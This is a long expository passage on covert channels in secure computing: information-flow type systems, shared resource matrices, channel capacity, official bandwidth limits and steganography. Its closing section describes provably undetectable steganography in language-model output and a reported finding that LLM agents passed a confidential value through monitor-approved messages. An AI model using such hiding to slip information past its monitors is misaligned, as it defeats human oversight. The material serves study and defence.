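Smith proves that every program obeying these rules satisfies noninterference. If two runs start with the same L values but different secrets, an assignment to an L variable has the same effect in both, because it uses only L variables. The runs can take different branches only when a condition is H, and those branches change no L variables. So if both runs finish, they end with the same L values.

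The third rule shows why it helps to examine code before it runs. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) considers a program that sets *l* to 0 and then changes it to 1 if *h* is true. If *h* is false, the second assignment never happens, so a monitor that blocks forbidden assignments has nothing to stop. Low still sees the 0 and learns that *h* is false. A type checker rejects the program because it also checks the branch that did not run.

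The theorem covers only the final values of variables. A program that loops forever unless the secret is 0 obeys all three rules, but it leaks to anyone who can see whether it finishes. Smith also describes a program that does the same number of array updates whatever the secret is. On a Sparc server, it took twice as long when the secret was 0, because it then alternated between two arrays that did not both fit in the processor's small, fast cache memory.

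Parallel threads can leak secrets despite the rules, even when Low sees only final values. In another of Smith's examples, three threads each obey the rules but together copy a whole secret into an L variable. One thread uses each bit of the secret to decide which of the other two goes first. Those two write opposite values to the same bit of the L variable, so its final value reveals the secret bit. Early type systems for threads prevented this by forbidding H conditions in loops, which made it hard to write useful programs.

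### Secure programs that the rules reject

The program *l := h; l := 0* always leaves 0 in *l*, so the final value of *l* reveals nothing about *h*. A type system rejects the program because of the first assignment. *A Logic for Information Flow Analysis with an Application to Forward Slicing* (Amtoft and Banerjee, 2007) says that a programmer would never write this, but that automatic program transformations might produce it. The typing rules also reject *h := l; l := h*, although the second assignment leaves *l* unchanged.

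Amtoft and Banerjee's analysis accepts such programs by recording, at each point in the program, which variables are independent of which initial values. After *l := h*, the value of *l* depends on the initial *h*. If *l := 0* then runs, it no longer does, so the analysis accepts the program. The set of possible independence statements is finite, so the analysis always finishes, even on loops. It still rejects some secure programs, such as *l := h − h*, because it uses only which variables an expression contains.

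Whether *l := h; l := 0* is secure depends on when Low can read *l*. If another thread can read *l* between the two assignments, it gets the secret. Dam studies a stricter definition of security, due to Sabelfeld and Sands, that considers each step of the program together with every value the variables might have at that point. *l := h; l := 0* is insecure under this definition. So is a program that sets *l* to 0 and then copies the secret only if *l* is 1, because another thread might change *l* in between.

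Dam proved that an algorithm can decide whether a program in a simple language with parallel threads meets this stricter definition, as long as the algorithm can answer questions about the language's expressions. It avoids the difficulty in Q because it does not have to work out which combinations of values occur. Rice's theorem does not apply because the definition depends on a program's individual steps as well as its result. For example, *l := 0* passes and *l := h; l := 0* fails, although both produce the same final values. The algorithm can still be slow because the number of points it must consider grows exponentially with the program's length.

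Many useful programs fail the rules because they actually release information, as a password checker does when it rejects a guess. Jif, an extension of Java with security types, lets programmers mark such releases as declassification. Smith cites a poker program of about 4,500 lines in Jif that needed several declassifications, for example to treat encrypted H data as L. The type system does not show that these releases are safe, so anyone relying on the program has to trust the programmer's judgement.

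### Formal flows

Tools for analysing operating-system kernels have a similar problem with false alarms. As Gligor describes, these tools assign information flows to each statement in a specification or program. For *a := b*, the tool generates a formula requiring *a* to be at least as secret as *b*. It combines the formulas along each path through the code and passes them to a theorem prover. Every formula the prover cannot prove marks a possible channel.

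This method finds every flow that leads to a covert channel in the text it analyses, but it also reports formal flows, the false alarms that Millen described. An analysis of SCOMP, a secure Honeywell system, left 68 formulas unproved, and only 14 of them represented flows that caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and 116 of them were false.

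One of Gligor's examples comes from Secure Xenix, a version of Unix. A system call stores an option from its caller in a message queue's record and returns a result that depends on that record. Programs at different secrecy levels make the call, so the record has no fixed level and the tool cannot prove that the flow is legal. The code prevents every illegal flow through the record by checking the caller's permissions before changing the record and again before reading it. The tool does not account for these checks because it looks only at the form of the statements.

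A flow that still looks possible after closer study may be useless to an attacker. The Unix operations for reading and writing files share an internal function, and some flows in that function occur only when it is writing. Calling the read operation can never trigger them. To show that a channel is real, an analyst has to find a sequence of operations that uses it. A more precise method took two programmer-years to apply to Secure Xenix by hand.

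### Kemmerer's matrix

Kemmerer's shared resource matrix does not require the analyst to assign secrecy levels to internal variables, which removes a major source of false alarms. It also works on ordinary English descriptions of a system. In the example below, R stands for "reads" and M for "modifies".

Suppose High is allowed to write files to a disk and Low is not allowed to use it. Every hour, on the hour, the system checks the disk and turns on a warning flag if space is short. Low can view a status page that shows the flag and the time of the last check.

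| Attribute | *write* (High) | *check* (system) | *status* (Low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free blocks | R, M | R | |
| Warning flag | | M | R |
| Time of last check | | M | R |

At first no row has both an M for High and an R for Low. The analyst then adds indirect reads. *Check* reads the number of free blocks and sets the flag accordingly, and *status* reads the flag, so *status* indirectly reads the number of free blocks. The analyst adds an R to the empty cell in the first row. The row now shows that High can modify an attribute that Low can read, which makes that attribute a potential channel.

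The analyst then looks for a way to use the channel. High can fill the disk or leave space on it just before each hourly check, and Low reads the bit from the flag. At one bit an hour, Millen's 512-bit key would take about three weeks to leak.

The last row could produce a false alarm. *Check* reads the number of free blocks and modifies the recorded time, so an analyst looking only at the letters might conclude that the time reveals how full the disk is. If the system records when the check started, the time reveals nothing. If it records when the check finished, and a fuller disk takes longer to check, the time is a second channel. The matrix is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to find out what the system does.

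The method does not produce the list of attributes or guarantee that the entries are correct. Gligor describes a comparison of two matrices for the same three internal variables of Secure Xenix's file system, one based on the reference manuals and the other on an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Even for the operations that the manuals linked to these variables, more than half of the R and M entries came only from the source code.

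The analysts in that comparison already knew which three variables to examine. If nobody has listed an attribute, the matrix has no row for it, and nothing in the matrix indicates that a row is missing. Design specifications often omit the code for auditing, debugging and measuring performance because designers consider it irrelevant to security, but its variables can still carry information. Source code potentially reveals every storage channel except those caused by hardware. A disk's arm or a processor's cache is not a variable in the kernel's code, so it appears in the matrix only if the analyst knows about it and adds a row.

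## Theory: measuring a leak in bits

Removing a channel can do more harm than the leak would. Separate quotas closed the channel through the shared disk, but they also stopped Low from using space that High did not need. The fallback is to leave the channel in place and prove a limit on how much it can carry, which requires a way to measure information.

### Mutual information and capacity

Claude Shannon's theory of communication, from 1948, measures information by how much it reduces the receiver's uncertainty. Suppose High sends a symbol *X* and Low receives a symbol *Y*, which noise may have altered. Before anything arrives, Low's uncertainty about *X* is its entropy:

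*H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)*

Here *p(x)* is the probability that High sends *x*, and the result is in bits. A 0 or 1 chosen by a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a symbol that Low can predict with certainty has an entropy of 0. Once Low has seen *Y*, an average uncertainty *H(X|Y)* remains. The mutual information is the difference:

*I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)*

The sender usually has no control over the noise but can choose how often to send each symbol. The capacity is the largest mutual information the sender can achieve by choosing these frequencies. Shannon proved that codes can make errors as rare as the two parties like at any rate below capacity, but not at rates above it.

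For example, suppose a channel delivers each bit correctly three times out of four, and High sends 0 and 1 equally often. Low starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about each bit sent and has 0.81 bits left after receiving it, so each use carries about 0.19 bits. In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) consider a channel with this error rate that passes one bit every thousand seconds. A spy who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question gets a first, unreliable answer after about 17 minutes. The noise only delays the leak, because if the Trojan keeps repeating the answer, the spy can be 99% sure of it after around five hours.

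Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) connected this theory with noninterference. If High does not interfere with Low, and High's actions are statistically independent of everyone else's, the mutual information between High's actions and Low's observations is zero. The converse is false. In Millen's example, a machine stores one bit, and any action by High, Low or a third user flips it. A single action by High changes what Low sees, so the machine violates noninterference. But if the third user is equally likely to have acted an odd or an even number of times, and Low does not know which, Low learns nothing about High from the bit. If the third user does nothing, Low learns 1 bit from each reading.

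The capacity of the same machine can therefore range from 0 to 1 bit per reading, depending on what a bystander does. A Trojan can wait until other users are inactive, so a capacity that depends on their activity is a poor guarantee. For this reason, Gligor tells analysts to assume that only the sender and receiver are running, even though other programs can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%.

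### Capacity per unit of time

If every use of a channel takes the same time, dividing the capacity per use by that time gives a rate. In a timing channel the symbols themselves take different times, and a sender can gain by favouring the quick ones. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the general formula for channels without memory, where *E(T)* is the average time per symbol:

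*C = max I(X;Y) / E(T)*

Suppose a noiseless channel has a short symbol that takes 1 tick and a long one that takes 2. Let *N(t)* be the number of different messages that last exactly *t* ticks. Each such message begins with a short symbol, leaving *t* − 1 ticks to fill, or with a long one, leaving *t* − 2:

*N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)*

The numbers of possible messages lasting 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 ticks are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, which are Fibonacci numbers. In 20 ticks there are 10,946 possible messages, enough to carry 13.4 bits, or 0.67 bits per tick. As the messages get longer, each extra tick multiplies the count by a factor that approaches 1.618, the positive solution of *x*² = *x* + 1. The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of this factor, about 0.69 bits per tick.

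The formula gives the same answer. If the sender uses the short symbol 62% of the time, then on average each symbol carries 0.96 bits and takes 1.38 ticks, which is 0.69 bits per tick. Using both symbols equally often gives only 0.67.

Millen extended this counting method to channels in which the time to send a symbol depends on the previous one. Gligor applies it to Secure Xenix on an IBM PS/2. In one channel, High fills the system's table of open files or leaves a slot free, and Low tries to open a file. From the measured times of these operations, Gligor calculates a capacity of 47.63 bits per second. A simpler method, which assumes equal numbers of 0s and 1s, gives 47.28. For a slower channel through directories, Gligor reports a capacity of 0.512 bits per second but 0.572 from the simpler method. Capacity is the maximum rate over all ways of using the channel, so at least one of those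 two figures must be wrong.

### Short secrets

Capacity describes what happens in the long run. Moskowitz and Kang show how badly it can mislead with a noiseless channel that carries one bit per use but takes twice as long each time. The first use takes 1 tick, the second 2, the third 4, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is:

*n / (2ⁿ − 1)*

This rate falls towards zero as *n* grows, so the channel's capacity is zero bits per tick. Yet it still delivers 4 bits in 15 ticks without error. If a tick is a millisecond, it delivers 10 bits in about a second and 20 bits in about 17 minutes. A 512-bit key is safe, but a four-digit PIN, which needs 14 bits, leaks in about 16 seconds.

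They also describe another zero-capacity channel, which transmits 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise after that. Gligor calls channels that carry a fixed amount of information and then disappear "transient", and recommends analysing them if that amount is large.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. An organisation would state what it can tolerate using three numbers: the length of a message in bits, the time it takes to leak, and how accurately it arrives. For instance, it might accept a system that could leak 10 bits in a week but reject one that could do so in a second. The limits can be stricter for more sensitive data. Moskowitz and Kang did not propose particular values or a general method for showing that a system meets the criterion.

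Some researchers define covert channels in a way that excludes one-off leaks. In *Covert channel detection using Information Theory*, Hélouët and Roumy (2011) say that two users have a covert channel only if they can use the system to simulate a communication channel with a capacity above zero. They reason that a covert channel should carry messages of any length, whereas interference may happen only once in a run. This definition excludes the channel that leaks 100 bits and then stops. It may suit an operator worried about a stream of unpaid messages, but it would be a dangerous test for a system that holds short passwords, because a one-off leak could reveal a whole password.

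### The chance of guessing a secret

Mutual information is an average, so it can hide a small chance of losing everything. Smith argued for measuring instead how likely an attacker is to guess the secret in one try. Take a random 64-bit secret and two programs:

- The first program outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1.
- The second program always outputs the last 8 bits of the secret.

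Measured by mutual information, the two programs leak almost the same amount, 8.2 bits on average for the first and 8 for the second. But an attacker who sees the first program's output learns the entire secret one time in eight, while an attacker who sees the second's still has to guess 56 bits, with a chance of success of about one in 72 quadrillion.

Smith's measure separates the two. Let *V* be the attacker's probability of guessing the secret correctly in one try before seeing the output, and *V′* the average probability afterwards. The min-entropy leakage is:

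*log₂ (V′ / V)*

Before either program runs, *V* is 2⁻⁶⁴. The first program raises it to about 2⁻³, a leakage of 61 bits. The second raises it to 2⁻⁵⁶, a leakage of 8 bits.

This measure is also limited because, as Alvim (2018) points out, it assumes that the attacker must guess the exact secret in one try, although an attacker may also benefit from guessing part of it or one of its properties. A generalisation called *g*-leakage lets the analyst specify what each guess is worth to the attacker. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a long-standing debate over whether to use Shannon's entropy or min-entropy. The disagreement is partly about what the attacker wants, which cannot be derived from a formula.

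### Capacities that no algorithm can compute

In a channel without memory, each use has the same noise whatever came before. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can compute the capacity of any such channel to any accuracy. But shared hardware often has memory. A disk arm, for example, stays where the last request left it.

A finite-state channel is the simplest description of such a case. It is always in one of a finite number of states, and the current state and the sender's input together determine the probability of each output and each next state. Elkouss and Pérez-García (2016) proved in *Memory effects can make the transmission capability of a communication channel uncomputable* that no algorithm can compute the capacity of every such channel with 10 inputs, 2 outputs and 62 states to within 1/5 of a bit. With two outputs, the capacity is at most 1 bit per use, so an error of 1/5 of a bit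 is large.

The proof relies on probabilistic automata, which can be pictured as machines with buttons. Pressing a button moves the machine from its current state to another with fixed probabilities, and some states count as accepting. The automaton's value is the highest probability of reaching an accepting state that any sequence of presses can attain or approach. Elkouss and Pérez-García use a family of automata that each have a value of either 1 or at most 1/2. Building on earlier results, they show that no algorithm can always tell which of the two is true of a given automaton.

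They turn each automaton into a channel. Every input to the channel consists of a button press and a data bit. If the automaton is in an accepting state, the data bit comes out unchanged, and otherwise the output is random. A sender would press the best sequence of buttons and then transmit data for as long as the automaton stays in an accepting state. Two extra buttons make this work:

1. "Freeze" leaves the automaton in its current state, so the sender can transmit a long run of data after a successful attempt.
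2. "Reset" returns it to the start, so that the sender can try again after an unsuccessful one.

Without the reset button, an automaton might have an even chance of getting stuck in a state that outputs only noise. Its value would be 1/2, but the channel's capacity would be zero, because half of all messages would be lost however the sender encoded them. With both buttons, the capacity equals the automaton's value. An algorithm that computed the capacity to within 1/5 would return at least 0.8 for a value of 1 and at most 0.7 for a value of 1/2 or less. No such algorithm can exist, because no algorithm can distinguish these two cases.

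Boche, Schaefer and Poor (2020), in *Shannon Meets Turing*, proved that capacity is uncomputable even for channels with two inputs, two outputs and two states. Suppose that a channel is perfect in one state and flips 11% of bits in the other, and that it switches state with probability λ at each use. If λ is zero, the channel never switches, and its capacity is 1 bit per use if it starts in the perfect state and 0.5 bits if it starts in the other. If λ is even slightly above zero, the channel eventually spends time in both states, and the starting state no longer affects its capacity.

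Take any program and let λ be 2⁻ˡ if the program stops after *l* steps, and zero if it never stops. Running the program for long enough approximates λ to any desired precision. But the capacities from the two starting states are equal if the program stops and differ by 0.5 if it runs forever, so an algorithm that computed both capacities would solve the halting problem.

For this family of channels, the difficulty disappears if λ is given as an exact fraction, because it is then obvious whether λ is zero. Elkouss and Pérez-García use probabilities that are exact fractions, so their result does not have this loophole. A measured probability is never exact, though, and no measurement can distinguish a channel that never changes state from one that does so extremely rarely. Grigorescu, Boche and colleagues (2022) proved in *Capacity of Finite State Channels with Feedback* that capacity remains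 uncomputable when the sender can see each previous output, as a Trojan sometimes can.

These theorems rule out an algorithm that works for every finite-state channel. As with the halting problem, they leave room for proofs about particular ones. A security argument also needs only an upper bound, and valid upper bounds are always available. Boche and colleagues use a standard result that, for a channel with *s* states and any number of uses *n*:

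*capacity ≤ Cₙ + (log₂ s) / n*

Here *Cₙ* is the most information per use that *n* uses can carry from the most favourable starting state, and an algorithm can compute it. Any *n* gives a true bound, although the work grows quickly because there are 2ⁿ input sequences even with two symbols. For a two-state channel, the bound at *n* = 10 includes an allowance of 0.1 bits per use for the unknown state.

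The analyst may not know how far the bound exceeds the true capacity. Boche and colleagues proved that no computable upper and lower bounds converge to the capacity of every finite-state channel. Such bounds do exist for the many channels whose starting state stops mattering over time. For the others, an analyst may have to accept an upper bound that makes a harmless channel look serious.

### Official limits

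*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (usually called the Orange Book), calls a rate above 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. According to Millen, these terminals were teletypes. The guideline describes rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most environments, since reducing them further could be expensive. It also recommends that systems be able to audit the use of channels that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

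The time it would take to leak two kinds of secret shows that a single threshold means little. The image below is Gligor's example of a classified satellite picture, with 512 × 512 pixels of 8 bits each.

| Rate | 256-bit key | One satellite image |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 5.8 hours |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 24 days |
| 0.1 bits per second | 43 minutes | 8 months |

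A limit of 1 bit per second may protect a large archive of images, but an encryption key could leak in less than five minutes at that rate. Even a channel too slow to need auditing could leak the key within an hour. For the leak to take a year, the limit would have to be about one bit every 34 hours. Gligor admits that no specific policy justifies the Orange Book's lower limits and that the right values depend on the threat to each system. Channels used in parallel can carry roughly the sum of their separate rates, but the Orange Book does not require analysts to add them up.

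Proctor and Neumann doubted that many security officers worry about how fast a secret leaks instead of whether it leaks, and thought most worry about both. They accepted slow channels where secrets expire before they can leak, as with some tactical military data, or where the data has a monetary value and an attack would cost more than it earned.

The current US catalogue of security controls sets no numerical limit on the bandwidth of covert channels. Control SC-31, as published on CSF Tools, requires an estimate of each channel's maximum bandwidth, and an optional enhancement requires reducing that bandwidth to a value the organisation chooses. SC-31 is not in the catalogue's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so each organisation has to decide whether it needs the analysis.

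### Adding noise and delay

The formula for capacity per unit of time shows two ways to reduce a channel's capacity. Adding noise leaves the receiver more uncertain, which lowers the mutual information. Adding delay increases the average time per symbol. Both can also slow down honest users.

Moskowitz and Kang calculate this trade-off for a database that keeps copies of Low's data at higher levels. An update by Low succeeds only if all the higher users agree to it. A Trojan at a higher level can send a 1 by refusing and a 0 by agreeing. If another user refuses when the Trojan sends a 0, Low receives a 1, so the system can add noise by making refusals more common. The table applies their formulas to a database with 13 other users.

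| Chance that each user refuses | Capacity (bits per attempt) | Average attempts per successful update without a Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 28 |

Cutting the capacity by 97% makes an honest update take 28 times as long, and the channel is still open.

Other channels can be slowed with less overhead. Many systems number their running programs in sequence. High can signal a bit by either starting a program or not, and Low can read it by checking whether two of its own programs get consecutive numbers. Gligor puts this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems, and says that assigning the numbers at random can make the rate negligible with almost no overhead. For channels that depend on using up a resource, designers can delay only the error message. This rarely affects honest programs, which seldom see the error, but it slows a spy who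 relies on the error to signal every 1 or every 0.

A technique called fuzzy time adds noise to many timing channels at once. The operating system gives programs a clock that differs from real time by a random amount, so a receiver cannot measure delays precisely. On a VAX computer, this appeared to slow the system by only 5–6%. As with any added noise, it reduces a channel's capacity but may not bring it to zero.

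### The dispute over elimination

In the early 1990s researchers disagreed over whether a practical system had to have covert channels. Moskowitz and Kang argued that it did, because reliable systems need acknowledgements. A Low program may send data to High, but it needs confirmation that the data arrived. This acknowledgement travels from High to Low, and a Trojan at High can encode a secret in its timing.

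One example is a payroll program in which the hours each employee has worked are Low data and pay is High. Each week, the pay program reads the hours, and a Low program then resets them to zero. The Low program must not reset them too early, so in an ordinary system it waits for the pay program to report that it has finished, and this report is a timing channel.

An earlier proposal had closed this channel by having a filter send Low an empty reply at once, whatever High does, while the system keeps old versions of the hours for the pay program to read later. Moskowitz and Kang accepted that this removed the channel but objected that it was unreliable. Storage is finite, so the system must eventually delete old versions, and it cannot check whether High has read them. If the request to the pay program gets lost, Low cannot detect this and resets the hours anyway.

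They offered the pump as a compromise. It is a trusted component that sits between Low and High and works as follows:

1. Low sends a message to the pump, which stores it in a buffer.
2. The pump acknowledges the message to Low after a partly random delay.
3. The pump passes the message to High and deletes its copy once High acknowledges it.

Low no longer sees exactly when High replies. But the pump bases its delays on a moving average of High's recent reply times, because otherwise a Low program could fill the buffer faster than a High program emptied it. A Trojan can therefore still influence the delays by changing its average speed, but it must keep this up over many messages to have much effect. Moskowitz and Kang called the pump "quasi-secure" and reported that it makes even short messages very hard to send quickly. They also found that it does not reduce performance when Low and High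 work at about the same speed.

Proctor and Neumann thought that designers should aim for no covert channels. They traced most of them to dynamic allocation, in which the system shares out processor time, memory or disk space according to current demand. Low can then detect how much High is using. Giving each level a fixed share closes the channel but wastes whatever a level does not use. Time protection, a later approach for processors, also divides up shared hardware.

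They suggested two other strategies that would waste less. An operator can change the shares by hand, using information that no Trojan can influence. Alternatively, High can borrow what Low is not using, provided Low cannot detect any difference when it gets the resource back. If taking a resource back from High is slow, the system must take just as long to give Low a resource that was free all along.

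Proctor and Neumann doubted that a general-purpose processor could serve several secrecy levels on these terms, because its kernel has too many shared resources. Their design gives each level its own processors. The levels share special disk drives, which let High read Low's files. Each drive follows a fixed timetable, and in each period it serves the lowest eligible level first and then any higher ones. Before the period ends, it moves the disk arm to a set position. High's activity in one period therefore can't affect the service Low gets in the next, which closes both the disk-arm channel and the workload channel.

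The two sides were closer than their conclusions suggest. Proctor and Neumann conceded that a practical system apparently could not let Low write to High reliably and automatically and still be free of covert channels. Reliable writing without such channels would require reserving enough space at High for every message Low might ever send. They believed that many applications, perhaps most, only need High to read Low's data, and that people could handle the rest by hand. Moskowitz and Kang considered acknowledgements an integral part of a dependable system.

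Proctor and Neumann were not certain that anyone could make such a disk drive without covert channels, since nobody had tried. Millen wrote in 1999 that the system had never been built, and suspected that potential sponsors preferred to keep believing it was impossible.

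## Theory: messages hidden inside permitted output

Proctor and Neumann's design gives High and Low separate processors, but even this would not stop High from leaking information inside a message it is allowed to send, such as the bill in Lampson's example. Isolating High strictly enough to prevent the leak would also block the bill.

### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, described this situation as a story about two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. The warden agrees to pass on their messages if he can read everything in them. He hopes to fool one of them with a forgery, so they insist on authenticating each message, which means attaching evidence of who wrote it. Alice corresponds to High and Bob to Low, but here the policy lets Alice write to Bob about anything except the escape.

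The problem came from arms control. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recalls a 1978 US plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages to Moscow would carry digital signatures that the Soviets could verify and the Americans could not forge. Simmons discovered that the signatures could also carry hidden information. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, so even a small channel could have revealed the missiles' positions.

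Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, begins with a one-bit case in which each message has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text under the warden's key. The warden decrypts what Alice sends, finds the text he expected and concludes that it hides nothing. But Bob can tell which form Alice used, and he reads it as a 0 or a 1. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

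Many signature schemes leave more room because the signer starts by picking a large random number. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, the signature on a message *m* is a pair of numbers, *x* and *y*. The signer picks *r* at random, calculates *x* from it, and then finds the *y* that satisfies:

*m = u·x + r·y*

Here *u* is the signer's secret key, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large public number. Anyone can verify the signature without learning *u* or *r*. The warden knows *m*, *x* and *y*, which leaves two unknowns, *u* and *r*. If Alice has told Bob *u*, he can solve for *r*. Alice can therefore use her hidden message as *r*, and it can be as long as the open message. However, knowing *u* also lets Bob forge her signature.

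According to Simmons, the earliest subliminal channels carried only a couple of bits, but by 1998 the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. At that rate, Millen's 512-bit key would leak in about three signatures.

### Counting the bits in a choice

These channels all use a choice that makes no difference to the open message. Suppose High may tell Low that a backup has finished, and the policy accepts four wordings:

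| Wording | Share of ordinary messages | Possible code |
|---|---|---|
| "Backup complete." | 1/2 | 00 |
| "The backup is complete." | 1/4 | 01 |
| "Backup has finished." | 1/8 | 10 |
| "The backup has finished." | 1/8 | 11 |

If High can word a message in four ways, the choice carries up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 256 such messages could leak a 512-bit key. In general, a choice among *N* acceptable messages carries at most log₂ *N* bits. Independent choices multiply the number of options. If High can also sign off in three ways, there are 12 possible messages, and each one sent can carry up to about 3.6 bits.

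This limit holds whatever code the sender uses, so it gives a simple proof for messages with a strict format. It is much less useful for free text. By this count, a 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could carry up to 1,329 bits. Most of those word sequences are nonsense, but nobody has a list of the ones a reader would accept.

### Perfect hiding

A sender who uses the code in the table risks giving itself away. Encrypted data contains all four codes about equally often, so "The backup has finished." would appear twice as often as it should. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, therefore treats detection as a statistical test. The warden sees a message and has to decide whether it came from the distribution of ordinary messages, *C*, or the distribution of messages with hidden content, *S*. Cachin measures the difference between them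 by their relative entropy:

*D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log₂ (C(x) / S(x))*

This is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In that case the hiding is perfect, and the warden does no better by reading the messages than by guessing without them.

For the backup messages, using all four wordings equally gives a relative entropy of 0.25 bits per message. If the warden fixes how often he is willing to accuse an innocent sender, his chance of missing a guilty one halves, in the long run, with every four messages he sees. If the relative entropy is zero, seeing more messages does not help him.

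Cachin describes a way to hide one bit perfectly. The sender divides the ordinary messages into two groups with the same total probability. Here, "Backup complete." forms one group and the other three wordings form the second. For each message, sender and receiver share a secret random bit that determines which group means 0. The sender picks the group that matches the bit to be sent, then chooses a wording from it in the usual proportions. Because the secret bit is random and the warden doesn't know it, both groups are equally likely to the warden, and every wording appears exactly as often as it normally would. A more efficient code could hide more than one bit per message, but not more than the entropy of the ordinary messages, which is 1.75 bits.

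Encrypting a hidden message does not by itself conceal that the message exists. In another of Cachin's examples, every ordinary message is a random string of bits with an even number of 1s. The sender puts an encrypted bit at the front and adjusts the last bit to make the number of 1s odd. The warden cannot read the hidden bit, but he can identify every message that contains one by counting the 1s.

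Whether a message is perfectly hidden also depends on what ordinary messages look like. If prisoners normally exchanged random bits, an encrypted escape plan would be perfectly hidden, but no warden would allow letters made of random bits. Cachin considered the crucial issue to be how accurately the assumed distribution matches real messages. Nobody knows the exact distribution of letters written by people.

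### Hiding from a warden with limited computing power

*Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, requires slightly less than perfect hiding, only that no warden with a realistic amount of computing time can detect the hidden messages. The warden may examine as many ordinary messages as he likes and choose what Alice hides. He then receives either messages that hide his chosen text or ordinary ones, and must decide which. His advantage is the difference between how often he answers "hidden" in the two cases. The hiding is secure if this advantage becomes negligible as the secret key gets longer.

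In one construction, Alice and Bob share a key for a function that labels every possible message 0 or 1. Alice draws ordinary messages until one has the label she wants to convey, then sends that message. Bob uses the key to work out its label.

The warden cannot detect this. If the labels were independent coin tosses, choosing a message by its label would favour no message over any other, so Alice's messages would have exactly the ordinary distribution. The real labels come from a pseudorandom function, and nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish its results from coin tosses. A warden who could detect Alice's messages could therefore break the pseudorandom function. Hopper and colleagues proved that his advantage is no greater than that of the best attack on the function running in roughly the same time.

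Cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Hopper and colleagues concluded that secure hiding is possible if and only if one-way functions exist. Most modern cryptography depends on them, so a defender who relies on encryption has to accept that undetectable hiding is possible too.

The construction needs a secret shared by sender and receiver, and enough variety in the permitted messages. Hopper and colleagues require the most likely message to have a probability below one half. "Backup complete." has a probability of exactly one half, so a single backup message just misses this requirement. But the sender can treat each pair of backup messages as a single message, and the most likely pair has a probability of only a quarter. Reducing the variety therefore slows the channel but doesn't close it unless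 no variety remains.

A shared secret is usually easy to arrange. Lampson's service and its owner's program have the same author, who can build the same key into both. *How to Subvert Backdoored Encryption* (Horel, Park and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens without a shared secret, when a government forces its citizens to use an official encryption scheme and can decrypt everything they send. The paper proves that no hiding method fixed in advance works for every kind of ordinary message, even if the messages have plenty of variety. But if the official scheme is secure against outsiders, two people who have never met can still establish a shared secret and communicate undetectably by hiding messages in the random choices the scheme makes as it encrypts.

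Hopper and colleagues also assume that Alice can draw independent samples of ordinary messages. They call this assumption the weakest point of their constructions in practice. A person may be unable to write several independent versions of the same letter.

When these conditions hold, inspecting the messages cannot prove that they hide nothing. Any practical test flags messages with hidden content about as often as ordinary ones, so a filter that blocks 1% of ordinary messages will block only about 1% of those with hidden content.

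This limit applies only to inspecting messages. Someone who has the sender's code might prove that its choice of wording never depends on a secret, for instance by comparing two copies of the program that hold different secrets. But confinement in Lampson's sense has to work for any program, so proving it requires removing the sender's freedom to choose its wording.

### Text sampled from a language model

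A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. This randomness gives the text the variety needed to hide a message. Anyone who can run the model can also calculate its exact distribution and draw as many samples as they like, which is not possible with a human writer.

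Yan and Murawaki (2026) proved in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* that text carrying a hidden message can have the same distribution as the model's ordinary text, with a relative entropy of zero at every token. In their experiments, the text carried almost as many hidden bits as its entropy allowed. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, their program hid up to about 1,555 bits per second of computing time, compared with the Orange Book's threshold of 100 bits per second for a fast covert channel.

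Yan and Murawaki point out that two earlier methods that aim at this standard miss it because they slightly distort the model's probabilities. A 2023 theorem, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) cites, characterises the schemes that hide messages perfectly by matching each one to a coupling, a way of pairing encrypted messages with texts that leaves both distributions unchanged.

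The more predictable a text is, the fewer bits it can hide. After "E." in an article about bacteria, the next token is almost certainly "coli". If one token has a probability of 99% and a single alternative has the other 1%, the choice has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Pang and Bai (2026) note in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* that large language models tend to produce low-entropy text, which severely limits how much it can hide. A long text can still hide a lot in total. If a model's text averages half a bit per token, 1,000 tokens can hide up to 500 bits, almost enough for Millen's key.

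These proofs compare hidden-message text with the same model's ordinary text. A warden who expects letters from a person might still notice that a machine wrote them, but he loses this clue if the permitted sender is a language model. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents can pass a confidential value to one another through messages that a monitor has approved.

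### Allowing only one valid output

The simplest way to remove the sender's choice is to accept only one message. If the policy accepts "Backup complete." and nothing else, the wording carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

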